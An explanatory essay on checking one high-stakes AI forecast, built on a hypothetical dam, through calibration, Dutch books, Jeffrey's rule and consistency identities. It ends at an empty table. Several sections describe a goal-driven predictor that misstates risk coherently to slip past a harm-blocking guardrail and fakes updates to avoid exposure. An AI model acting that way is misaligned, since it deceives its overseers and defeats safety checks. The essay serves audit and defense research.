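# Checking a single high-stakes probability against related low-stakes questions

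## A forecast that matters and cannot be scored

A probabilistic forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a claim, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Meteorologists have issued such forecasts for generations, and AI systems now produce them for almost any question a person can put into words. A predictor is an AI system that takes a question, possibly with conditions attached, and returns a probability. *The Case for Scientist AI* introduces a predictor that LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, is building. In one of its examples, the predictor is given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

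Q(H) is the predictor's answer about an event H, and P(H) is the honest posterior, the probability that the available evidence supports. Evidence can mislead, so P can too, but it is the most that anyone can fairly ask of a forecaster.

Suppose a dam's operator wants to raise the reservoir behind it. H is the event that the dam fails within ten years if the operator raises it. The evidence supports P(H) = 0.20, but the predictor returns Q(H) = 0.02. Event B is a seepage alarm at the dam within six months. B has probability 0.60 if H is true and 0.05 if H is false, so P(B) = 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.16. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

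The question about H is the target question, the one high-stakes forecast being checked. The gap between 0.02 and 0.20 is a slant, which means a systematic difference in one direction between Q(H) and P(H), whatever its cause. A slant could come from sparse data on old dams or from a goal that the system picked up in training. The usual ways of judging a forecaster would almost certainly miss this slant.

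### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration compares stated probabilities with frequencies. In an example from Gopalan and Hu (2025), *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, it rains on 60% of the days when a calibrated predictor gives a 60% chance of rain. A calibrated predictor can still be of little use. If it rains on 30% of all days, a predictor that answers 0.30 every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Two calibrated predictors can even give 60% and 30% for the same day, because each number is an average over a different collection of days.

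The Brier score measures something closer to accuracy. It takes its name from a meteorologist at the U.S. Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), whose *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* took up a dispute, by then more than half a century old, over how to grade weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, code the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and square the difference between forecast and outcome. A forecast of 0.70 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. (Brier's original formula gives twice these values.)

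Suppose the right probability is p and the forecaster answers q. The expected score is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can remove it. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for giving the wrong number, and it vanishes only when q equals p, so honest reporting gives the best expected score. Gopalan and Hu set out the same decomposition for squared loss in general and note that nobody observes p. Only outcomes are visible, so a poor score could reflect a bad forecaster or an unpredictable world, and the score alone cannot separate the two.

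### One answer among a million

For the dam, the honest answer of 0.20 has an expected score of 0.16, and the slanted answer of 0.02 has an expected score of 0.1924. The difference is 0.0324, the square of the 0.18 gap between the two answers. That penalty is noticeable on a single question, but averaged over a million questions it is only 0.0000000324.

No audit could find a difference of that size. If all million questions resembled this one, luck in the outcomes would typically move the average score by about 0.00024, some seven thousand times as much. A harsher scoring rule doesn't help. Under the logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors more heavily, the expected penalty for the slanted answer is about 0.30, which adds only 3 in 10 million to the average over a million questions. With smaller probabilities, the Brier score barely reflects the error even on the question itself.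 Answering 0.0001 where 0.01 is right understates the risk a hundredfold but adds only about 0.0001 to the expected score.

A calibration check would not reveal the error either. Suppose the predictor answered 0.02 to 10,000 questions, and that this is the right probability for all of them except the dam. The dam's higher probability raises the expected number of events from 200 to 200.18, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 14 in either direction.

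Statisticians have long known that good overall calibration does not validate a single forecast. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) treats overall calibration as a minimal "sanity check". Forecasters who take their own probabilities seriously must be certain that they will pass it in the long run, so failing it discredits them, but passing it leaves much unsettled. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) states more directly that calibration measures average performance and does not guarantee that any individual probability is correct.

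One response is to check calibration in smaller groups. Gopalan and Hu describe a medical predictor that is calibrated over the whole population but badly miscalibrated for patients with a particular history, who are too few to noticeably change the overall result. Multicalibration requires calibration within each of many chosen subgroups, so it would catch this error if those patients were one of the subgroups. It helps as long as the group is large enough to measure a frequency, but a single dam gives only one outcome.

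That single outcome is also unreliable evidence of which answer was better. If the dam stands for ten years, the slanted answer of 0.02 scores 0.0004 and the honest answer of 0.20 scores 0.04, where lower is better. If the dam fails, they score 0.9604 and 0.64. The dam has an 80% chance of standing, so the slanted answer will probably get the better score. Repeated trials would reveal the difference, but the operator has only one dam. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) observes that two forecasters who give different probabilities cannot both be right, and that the outcomes will show this if there are many such rounds. With twenty independent dams of the same kind, a probability of 0.20 would imply about a 1% chance of seeing no failures, while 0.02 would imply about 67%.

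### Outcomes that never arrive

Some forecasting questions are easy to score. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Guo (2026) had four frontier models forecast each of the tournament's 104 matches. Every match began after the models' training data ended, and each forecast could be scored as soon as the match was over. None of the four models achieved a better Brier score than the betting market. The models picked the same favourite in 92% of matches, yet their returns on virtual bets ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%, so even in this easy setting, headline accuracy did not reveal large differences in the models' returns.

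The dam question has none of these advantages. It concerns one structure, and the answer may not be known for up to ten years, long after the operator has to decide. It is also conditional on raising the reservoir, so if the operator leaves the level alone, nobody will learn whether raising it would have made the dam fail.

The forecast affects whether it can be tested. A forecast of 0.20 would probably stop the project, leaving the question without an outcome. A forecast of 0.02 lets the project go ahead, and the dam will probably hold, which will make the forecast look accurate. If the dam does fail, the predictor's defenders can point out that 2% events happen.

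A forecast can also change what it describes. LawZero's example is a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then, playing for Brazil, throws the game. This can also happen without malice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions election forecasts that sway the election. Similarly, a public warning about a dam may lead its operator to reinforce it, and ten years without a failure would then be no evidence that the warning was wrong. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets a formal condition: a number is fit to release if the predictor still gives the same number after accounting for the effects of releasing it. Several numbers may meet this condition, or none may. Meeting it usefully makes a forecast consistent with its own publication, but the outcome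 needed to score the forecast is still missing.

### When the forecast opens the gate

In most uses, a forecast is one input among several, and a person with other sources can overrule a bad one. A bad forecast is most worrying when the predictor's own estimate of harm decides what happens next, as in LawZero's Scientist AI project. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first be used to monitor other AI systems and block actions whose estimated risk of harm exceeds a threshold.

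The design centres on a predictor that LawZero intends to train toward the honest posterior. The training data separate established facts from records of what sources claimed, so a false claim enters only as the fact that a certain source made it. Training does not reward the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world, and Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor disinterested. They use "honest" to mean only that the answers depend on the evidence and the starting assumptions, without regard to consequences. The answers may still be mistaken.

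Ordinary software around the predictor controls which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, it has the predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm both if the answer is released and if it is not. The software compares the two probabilities in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which moving from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as moving from 33% to 50%. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount, the software withholds it. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would succeed and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, and the software withholds the answer. The 2025 proposal applies the same idea to the actions of other AI systems.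 The predictor estimates the probability of harm from each candidate action before it goes ahead.

Suppose an AI system manages the reservoir, and a guardrail blocks any plan that the predictor gives more than a 5% chance of destroying the dam. The guardrail then depends on the predictor's estimate of harm. If the predictor answers 0.02 instead of 0.20 for the plan to raise the water, the guardrail lets the plan through, even if the predictor has answered every other question honestly.

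Bengio and colleagues try to keep such questions from being neglected by requiring the training objective to give a minimum share of its weight to questions about harm. This helps harm questions as a group but does much less for any single one. If a tenth of the weight is spread evenly over 100,000 harm questions, each gets one millionth of the total.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their accuracy result, which concerns confident errors. For a chosen margin, say 0.10, the predictor fails on a question if its answer lies within half the margin of 0 or 1 while the honest posterior lies more than the full margin from that same end. The dam forecast is a failure because the predictor's answer, 0.02, is below 0.05 and the posterior, 0.20, is above 0.10. They prove that the share of such failures shrinks toward zero as training continues, assuming the predictor's answers converge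 to the posterior across the questions it receives in use. But "the guarantee we provide is distributional," they write, and any predictor with a finite amount of training may still answer rare questions with too much confidence. They compare these questions to untested regimes in which a well-established scientific theory breaks down, and suggest extra caution, such as wider confidence intervals, where safety is at stake.

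In this result, a rare question is one that seldom comes up, regardless of how much depends on the answer. A question about one particular dam may come up only once. The paper's safety argument doesn't cover a harmful mistake on such a question, because its theorem on dangerous predictors deals with harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's statement accompanying the paper, likewise lists one-off honest mistakes among the things the argument does not cover by itself.

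One partial remedy is to also ask lower-stakes questions that the laws of probability link to the target question. Examples are rewordings of it, questions about separate steps on the way to a failure, and the chance of a seepage alarm given that the dam will fail. If a predictor understates the target probability, its other answers must either be inconsistent with it or be distorted too, and people may be able to check some of those answers.

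## A predictor can be coherent and slanted

Suppose a predictor gives a dishonest forecast of 0.02 for H, the dam's failure, but answers three related questions honestly: 0.60 for a seepage alarm if the dam will fail, 0.05 for an alarm if it will hold, and 0.16 for an alarm overall. These four probabilities are inconsistent, because the first three imply that the overall chance of an alarm is 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.061. Checking this requires no knowledge of dams. But if the predictor also changes its overall alarm forecast to 0.061, the four probabilities become consistent, and the dam forecast is as wrong as before.

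Answers are coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution. Only the second set of answers is coherent. The classic arguments for coherence show what it rules out and why a slanted forecast can still be coherent.

### Prices that guarantee a loss

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, defined coherence in 1937 through betting, an idea the philosopher Frank Ramsey had mentioned briefly about a decade earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the construction, which treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 2% chance should consider 2 cents a fair price for buying or selling its ticket. An opponent then chooses which tickets to trade and whether to buy or sell each one. If some set of trades makes money for the opponent whatever happens,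 that set is a Dutch book, and de Finetti called the prices incoherent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example in which a bettor assigns a probability of 0.75 to a claim and 0.30 to its negation. The bettor therefore pays an opponent $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bettor spends $105 to receive $100. If the two probabilities had added up to less than 1, the opponent would have bought both tickets instead of selling them.

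Conditional probabilities can also be treated as prices. The probability of "B given H" is the price of a bet on B that is cancelled, with a full refund, if H is false. These bets are enough to catch the predictor that misstates only the dam forecast. The opponent makes four trades at the predictor's prices, and the table shows the opponent's gain in dollars.

| Trade | Fails, alarm | Fails, no alarm | Holds, alarm | Holds, no alarm |
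|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a ticket on the alarm at 0.16 | −0.84 | +0.16 | −0.84 | +0.16 |
| Buy "alarm given failure" at 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy "alarm given no failure" at 0.05 | 0 | 0 | +0.95 | −0.05 |
| Buy 0.55 of a ticket on failure at 0.02 | +0.539 | +0.539 | −0.011 | −0.011 |
| Total | +0.099 | +0.099 | +0.099 | +0.099 |

The opponent makes 9.9 cents in every case, which is the difference between the predictor's price for the alarm (0.16) and the price its other three answers imply (0.061).

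The Dutch book theorem generalises this. An opponent can construct such a book whenever a set of prices breaks the probability axioms. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the axioms. A set of prices is therefore safe from a Dutch book exactly when it fits a single probability distribution.

Philosophers still argue over whether this shows that rational people must obey the axioms. Nobody has to bet, and an opponent who reversed every trade would give the incoherent bettor a sure gain, which Alan Hájek calls a "Czech Book". These objections matter less when checking a predictor, because the opponent's profit is then only a way to find and measure a contradiction that exists whether or not anyone bets.

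The axioms require a probability of 1 for every logical truth, including those nobody has proved, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that making a book may depend on knowing some very complicated logical truth. This difficulty does carry over to auditing, because auditors can only test connections they know about. If two questions are linked by a long engineering derivation that nobody has carried out, the predictor can contradict itself on them without anyone noticing.

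An opponent can't make a Dutch book against prices of 2 cents for failure and 98 cents for no failure, or 20 and 80, or 0.01 and 99.99. An opponent who knew that the honest probability was 0.20 would buy failure tickets at 2 cents and expect to make 18 cents on each. But that opponent would lose the 2 cents 80% of the time, so the purchase is a good bet but not a Dutch book. To recognise it as a good bet, the auditor would need to know P(H), and the auditor doesn't.

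Testing coherence without reference to the facts can be useful. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) looks for Dutch books in language models' answers to forecasting questions because any Dutch book must be a failure of logic, whatever information the model has about the world. The paper calls calibration, which compares forecasts with outcomes, "an external and orthogonal criterion".

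### A better score in every outcome

De Finetti also defined coherence using a penalty for inaccuracy instead of bets. The penalty is the squared error that underlies the Brier score. Under this definition, a set of forecasts is incoherent if another set would have a lower total penalty however events turned out. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains that exactly the same forecasts are coherent under both definitions.

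Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended the result from squared error to every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Their theorem has two parts:

- If a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast has a strictly lower penalty in every possible outcome.
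- If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every outcome.

Here a forecast means a list of probabilities, one for each event. The proof is geometric. Each possible outcome is a list of ones and zeros, which can be treated as a point in space. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these points, and together they form a shape with no dents. An incoherent forecast lies outside the shape, and moving it to the nearest point of the shape brings it closer to every possible outcome. The meaning of "nearest" depends on the scoring rule, and for the Brier score it is ordinary distance. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) measures how incoherent a set of beliefs is by its distance to the nearest coherent forecast.

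Suppose a predictor gives the dam a 0.02 chance of failing and a 0.90 chance of holding. The nearest coherent forecast raises both by 0.04, to 0.06 and 0.94. If the dam fails, the total squared penalty falls from 1.7704 to 1.7672, and if it holds, from 0.0104 to 0.0072. The revision lowers the penalty by 0.0032 either way, so a forecaster could adopt it without knowing anything more about the dam.

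But the revised forecast still understates the risk by a wide margin. The theorem guarantees an improvement on the original list, but the revision is the closest coherent forecast, which may be far from the honest one. The procedure can even make a correct answer wrong. Suppose a predictor gives the correct probability that the dam will fail, 0.20, but gives 0.72 for the dam holding. The same procedure changes these to 0.24 and 0.76, which lowers the total penalty in both outcomes but makes the failure probability, the answer that mattered, less accurate.

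If the slanted forecast is coherent, the second part of the theorem implies that the honest forecast can't dominate it. If the dam holds, a forecast of 0.02 for failure and 0.98 for holding scores better than the honest 0.20 and 0.80. The honest forecast has the better expected score, but only someone who already has P(H) can calculate that expectation.

### A slanted predictor that passes every identity

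A rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey makes it easy to build a predictor that is slanted but perfectly coherent. Jeffrey designed it for learning from uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight that makes it look probably green. The glimpse changes the probability that the cloth is green without making it certain. Jeffrey's rule then updates all other probabilities by changing only the weights on the two cases, green and not green, and keeping every probability conditional on either case the same.

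The same rule works for a probability that has no business changing. Pick any false value q for the target question and answer every question about any event A with

Q(A) = q·P(A given H) + (1 − q)·P(A given not-H).

The predictor answers as an honest one would if the dam's chance of failing really were q. With q = 0.02, it gives the following answers in the dam example.

| Question | Honest answer | Slanted answer |
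|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Alarm | 0.16 | 0.061 |
| Failure and alarm | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Alarm given failure | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Alarm given no failure | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Failure given alarm | 0.75 | 0.197 |
| Failure given no alarm | 0.095 | 0.0085 |

Every identity holds in the slanted column. For example, multiplying the chance of failure by the chance of an alarm given failure gives 0.012, and so does multiplying the chance of an alarm by the chance of failure given an alarm. The identities must hold because Q is a weighted average of two probability distributions, and any such average is itself a probability distribution. Asking a million more questions and comparing the answers with each other would reveal no inconsistency, even with no allowance for rounding or noise. The same is true for any other q between 0 and 1, including 0.0001.

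The slant also persists when evidence comes in. An alarm is 12 times as likely if the dam will fail as if it will hold, so it multiplies the odds of failure by 12. Both predictors apply this factor correctly, but the slanted predictor's odds start out too low by a factor of 12.25, and they stay too low by that factor after any evidence it handles correctly. After an alarm, its probability of failure is 0.197, close to the honest predictor's probability before the alarm, while the honest predictor's is now 0.75.

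Jeffrey's rule is also, in a precise sense, the least disruptive way to install a false value for H. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved this in *Updating Subjective Probability* (1982). Their measure of disruption is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up Q(x)·ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over all the detailed ways x that the world could turn out. It is zero when Q and P agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Write p for P(H). For any distribution Q that gives H probability q, the divergence splits into three parts:

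- q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which depends only on the answer about H
- q times the divergence between Q and P among the cases where H is true
- (1 − q) times the divergence between Q and P among the cases where H is false.

Choosing q fixes the first part, which is about 0.153 in the dam example. The other two parts are never negative, and they are both zero only if Q leaves the probabilities within each case unchanged, as Jeffrey's rule does, so any other coherent way of answering 0.02 for H has a larger total divergence.

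Minimizing the total doesn't make each separate answer as accurate as possible. A predictor could keep its answer about the alarm at 0.16 by misstating one of the conditional probabilities instead.

A system can produce the slanted column without deliberately adjusting any answers. If it calculates all its answers from one internal distribution, and that distribution has the wrong value for H but is otherwise sound, the slanted column comes out automatically. A deliberate liar would have to keep careful track of thousands of answers to produce the same column. Some current models are incoherent even on simple questions. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports that a commercial model built to output probabilities gave a statement and its negation probabilities that missed the required total of 1 by 0.064 on average, though it also cites a comparison in which GPT-5 met this requirement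 almost perfectly. As systems become better at consistent reasoning, the slant caused by a wrong value for H will follow Jeffrey's rule more closely.

### The trace in other answers

The slanted predictor contradicts the world, though it never contradicts itself, and some of the questions it gets wrong may have answers that people can observe soon. The honest answer about the alarm is

P(B) = p·P(B given H) + (1 − p)·P(B given not-H).

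Subtracting this from the slanted answer, and ignoring the sign, leaves

|Q(B) − P(B)| = |q − p| · |P(B given H) − P(B given not-H)|.

The first factor is the size of the slant on the target question, and the second is how much the probability of B depends on H. For the dam, the trace is 0.18 × 0.55 = 0.099, which is also the amount the opponent won from the predictor that did not slant its alarm forecast. Moving the alarm forecast to 0.061 avoids the sure loss but introduces an error of the same size in a forecast that people will be able to check within six months.

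If B is unrelated to the dam, the second factor is zero and so is the trace. The second factor can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when B is effectively H or its opposite. So the slant never moves the probability of any other event by more than it moves the target's. It can move conditional answers further. For example, the answer about failure given an alarm is off by 0.55. But that question is also about whether the dam will fail, and nobody can score it any sooner than the original.

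Auditors also see only whether an alarm happens, never P(B). An alarm would favour the honest predictor by a factor of about 2.6, since it gave an alarm a probability of 0.16 and the slanted predictor gave it 0.061. Most likely there will be no alarm, which would slightly favour the slanted predictor, since it gave that outcome a probability of 0.939 and the honest predictor gave it 0.84.

More signs would help. Suppose an auditor has n independent signs, each as informative as the alarm, and counts how many occur. The auditor wants at most a 5% chance of accusing a predictor whose 0.061 is correct, and an 80% chance of catching one when the right figure is 0.16. Under the usual normal approximation, the auditor needs

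n = [(1.645·√(0.061 × 0.939) + 0.842·√(0.16 × 0.84)) / 0.099]² ≈ 50.

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% false accusation rate and the 80% detection rate. The approximation is slightly optimistic. An exact calculation for 50 signs puts the best threshold at seven, with a false accusation rate of 3% and a detection rate of 71%.

The auditor needs far more signs when each one is weaker. If an alarm had a probability of 0.10 given failure and 0.05 otherwise, the trace would be 0.009 and the auditor would need about 3,900 signs. Rarer catastrophes also require more signs. With the original alarm, but an honest probability of 0.01 and a stated one of 0.0001, the trace is about 0.005 and the auditor needs roughly 10,000 signs.

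Fifty signs of this quality can't all concern the same dam and be independent of each other. Each alarm has a correlation of 0.60 with failure. When signs are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of their correlations with failure add up to at most 1. Each alarm contributes 0.36, so at most two can be independent.

Readings from fifty sensors on a single dam would instead be correlated, because they would all depend on the condition of that dam. If the sensors' individual errors were independent, about 60% of them would go off at a dam that will fail and about 5% at a dam that will hold. The dam has an 80% chance of holding, so the auditor would probably see a figure near 5% and conclude that the slanted 6.1% was about right. The readings would be excellent evidence about whether the dam will fail, but little evidence about whether 0.20 had been the right forecast beforehand.

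So the figure of 50 applies to a predictor that understates the risk in the same way at about 50 separate dams. This is realistic if the slant comes from a general fault, such as under-reported failures in the training data. A slant confined to one dam leaves only one or two such signs, and an auditor would need another way to find out what P(B) should have been.

### Three causes behind the same answers

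The definition of a slant leaves its cause open. Three predictors, all answering 0.02 for the dam, show how much that covers.

The first predictor has poor data because it never received an engineer's report, held in the operator's files, of cracks in the foundation. Such a report is 12.25 times as likely for a dam that will fail as for one that will hold. The predictor's evidence supports failure odds of 1 to 49, a probability of 0.02, while the full file supports odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20.

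The second predictor has read the report but started from an unusual prior, the set of probabilities it held before seeing the evidence. Its initial odds of failure were 12.25 times lower than dam records would justify, though it then updated correctly on everything.

The third predictor acquired a goal during training, and it tends to favour answers that let projects go ahead. It calculates a probability of 0.20 internally but answers every question as if the probability were 0.02.

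If the cracks affect the chance of an alarm only through the chance of failure, all three give exactly the answers in the table's slanted column. A check that works only with those answers must therefore give the same result for all three. It can't detect a motive, though it can detect a slant if it has enough outside information about signs such as the alarm.

Whether all three count as slanted depends on what P(H) means. In the first case, the report exists and the operator has it, so the available evidence supports 0.20 and the predictor's 0.02 is slanted. If the engineer had never written the report, P(H) would be 0.02 and the same answer would not be slanted, even though the foundation would be just as cracked. Anyone who runs a check must therefore first decide whose evidence counts as available.

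The odd prior raises a harder problem, because coherence puts very few limits on a reasoner's starting probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, some coherent priors lead a person who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, to become less confident that the next one will be black. Subjective Bayesians hold that any coherent prior is permissible. On that view, the evidence alone doesn't support 0.20 over 0.02, and the second predictor has made no mistake. Objective Bayesians also want priors to be free from bias, which usually means spreading probability evenly unless there is a reason not to, but they have long argued over how to do this.

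For dams, the dispute matters little in practice, because records of past failures rule out very low starting odds for most purposes. For an event without precedent, the auditor has to choose and defend a reference prior, and "slanted" then means slanted relative to that prior. Even if the second predictor is slanted, it would count as honest in the sense that Bengio and colleagues use for LawZero's design, because its answers depend only on its evidence and starting assumptions.

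The predictor with a goal fits the definition most easily, but the goal alone doesn't make it slanted. Suppose it would give a false probability for any dam with more than a 5% chance of failing, and the evidence on this dam supports 0.02. It then answers 0.02 and has no slant, so even a perfect check would find nothing wrong. A predictor that answers 0.02 to one wording of the question and 0.35 to another is seriously incoherent, but it isn't slanted if its errors are noise with no consistent direction.

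The reservoir's guardrail lets the plan through in all three cases, but the right next step depends on the cause. Giving the first predictor the missing report would raise its answer to 0.20, while the second already has the report and would stay at 0.02. The third could also stay at 0.02, but if that risked exposing it, it could act as if the report were new to it and move to 0.20, just as the first would. The operator would then have the right probability for this dam but still wouldn't know whether to expect the same error at the next dam.

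## What rewordings, complements and conditional questions test

An auditor who doubts the predictor's answer of 0.02 can't look up P(H), but can ask about the same dam in other words and in combination with other events. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed testing AI systems this way when nobody knows the right answers. If a system's answers violate a relation that the right answers must satisfy, at least one of the system's answers is wrong, though the auditor can't tell which.

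The table applies six such relations to the dam. H′ is a rewording of H, and B is again the seepage alarm. In the third column, the predictor misstates only Q(H). In the fourth, its answers have a coherent slant built with Jeffrey's rule.

| Identity | What must hold | Only Q(H) misstated | Coherent slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Q(H) = Q(H′) | 0.02 and 0.20 | 0.02 and 0.02 |
| Negation | Q(H) + Q(not-H) = 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
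| Implication | Q(H and B) ≤ Q(H) | 0.12 and 0.02 | 0.012 and 0.02 |
| And/or | Q(H) + Q(B) = Q(H and B) + Q(H or B) | 0.18 and 0.36 | 0.081 and 0.081 |
| Product rule | Q(H) · Q(B given H) = Q(H and B) | 0.012 and 0.12 | 0.012 and 0.012 |
| Expected evidence | Q(H) = Q(B) · Q(H given B) + Q(not-B) · Q(H given not-B) | 0.02 and 0.20 | 0.02 and 0.02 |

The first predictor fails all six checks and the second passes them all. The checks differ in which unintentional mistakes they reveal and in how many other answers a slanted predictor has to change to pass.

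### Rewordings and complements

A rewording of the target question might be "If the operator raises the reservoir, will the dam fail in the next decade?" Asking it reveals a predictor whose answers depend on phrasing. The auditor must check that both wordings describe the same event. If a partial breach counts as a failure but not as a collapse, a predictor is right to give "collapse" a lower probability than "fail". A slanted predictor can pass this test just by recognising the event and repeating 0.02.

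The complement is "If the operator raises the reservoir, will the dam hold for ten years?" It must keep the condition, because otherwise it also covers a future in which the operator does not raise the reservoir, and the two answers need not add up to 1. This check reveals a lean towards "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues gave an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, 480 pairs, each a statement and its negation. The model rejected both statements in 196 pairs, judging by the probabilities of the first word of its answers. A slanted predictor that answers 0.02 to one question and 0.80 to its complement can pass the check by changing only the 0.80 to 0.98.

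### Events inside other events

If one event implies another, the first can't be more probable than the second. A dam that fails within five years also fails within ten, so a predictor that answers 0.03 for five years and 0.02 for ten probably gave too little weight to the deadline.

This inequality restricts a slanted predictor in only one direction. It must give a probability of 0.02 or less to every event that implies failure within ten years, such as failure within five years or failure within ten years combined with an alarm. But it can give its honest estimate for failure within twenty years, because any answer of at least 0.02 is allowed. Together, the two answers might imply a very safe first decade and a dangerous second one, which an engineer would find odd but which is consistent with the laws of probability.

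The and/or identity needs answers to four questions: whether the dam will set off the alarm, whether it will fail, whether it will do both, and whether it will do at least one. The last two questions can reveal the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a detailed story, such as an alarm and then a failure, as more probable than the failure alone.

A slanted predictor can satisfy the identity without following Jeffrey's rule. It could keep the honest 0.16 for the alarm and answer 0.012 for "failure and alarm" and 0.168 for "failure or alarm". Both sides of the identity then equal 0.18. But these answers imply that a dam that will hold has a 15% chance of an alarm, when the honest figure is 5%. An auditor can still find this inconsistency by asking how likely an alarm is if the dam will hold.

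### Conditional questions

For the product rule, the auditor asks "If the dam is going to fail within ten years, will the seepage alarm go off within six months?" and multiplies the answer by Q(H). An honest predictor could fail the check by confusing this question with its reverse. The chance of an alarm given failure is 0.60, but the chance of failure given an alarm is 0.75. Using the second number in place of the first gives 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 instead of 0.12. Writing the product rule in both directions and setting the results equal gives Bayes' rule, Q(H given B) · Q(B) = Q(B given H) · Q(H).

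A predictor that answers 0.02 for failure must lower its honest answer of 0.12 for "failure and alarm", because otherwise the probability of an alarm given failure would have to be 6. The product rule also extends to chains of conditional questions, which an auditor can use to break a forecast into steps.

Under expected evidence, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities that would follow each possible finding, weighted by the chance of that finding. This check reveals a predictor that raises its estimate whenever a question mentions a condition. Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 0.20 for failure, 0.75 for failure given an alarm, and 0.25 for failure given no alarm. If the chance of an alarm is 16%, the weighted average of the last two is 0.33, not 0.20. When both possible findings would raise the probability, the original estimate should already be higher.

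This identity is harder for a slanted predictor to satisfy. The honest answers for an alarm (0.16) and for failure given an alarm (0.75) multiply to 0.12, so this one term of the average is already six times the stated total. If the predictor keeps its answer for an alarm at 0.16, it can satisfy the identity only by lowering its answer for failure given an alarm from 0.75 to at most 0.125.

An auditor should ask each of these questions in a separate conversation. Filbry and colleagues found frequent violations when they asked language models related forecasting questions in separate conversations, and far fewer within a single conversation, where a model can match its new answers to its earlier ones.

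### Putting a price on inconsistency

Real predictors rarely satisfy an identity exactly, so an auditor needs a way to measure violations and a tolerance, the amount of disagreement allowed before a check fails. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency with an arbitrage metric, the largest profit the inconsistency would let a trader guarantee. At fixed prices, a trader could repeat a winning set of bets without limit, so the paper uses an imaginary market whose prices adjust as the trader bets. Moving the price of an event from q to r earns the trader ln(r/q) if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't.

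Suppose a predictor gives an event probability a and its negation probability b. The metric is then

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The trader's profit is zero when the two answers, a and b, add up to 1. Suppose the answers are 0.5 that the event will happen and 0.6 that it won't. The trader moves the first price down to about 0.45 and the second down to about 0.55. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.107 on the first price and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The profit is about 0.01 either way. Paleka and colleagues used this as their tolerance, so a check fails if it scores 0.01 or more.

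The metric weighs errors more heavily near 0 and 1, so answers of 0.89 and 0.01, which miss a total of 1 by 0.10, score 0.057, higher than the same miss would score with both answers near 0.5. All ten of the study's checks use the same unit of profit, so an auditor can compare and add their scores. If the predictor answers 0.02 for the dam failing and 0.80 for it holding, the pair scores 0.105, more than ten times the tolerance. Answers of 0.02, 0.60 and 0.12 score 0.060 on the product rule check.

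However, a tolerance of 0.01 is loose for rare events. Answers of 0.02 and 0.057 to two wordings of the dam question would pass, even though the reservoir's 5% guardrail would allow the plan on the first answer and block it on the second. Answers of 0.0001 and 0.01 would also pass, though they differ by a factor of a hundred. An auditor of small probabilities needs a stricter tolerance or a comparison in log-odds.

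### Consistency and accuracy in early models

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. To check monotonicity, they asked about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
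|---|---|---|
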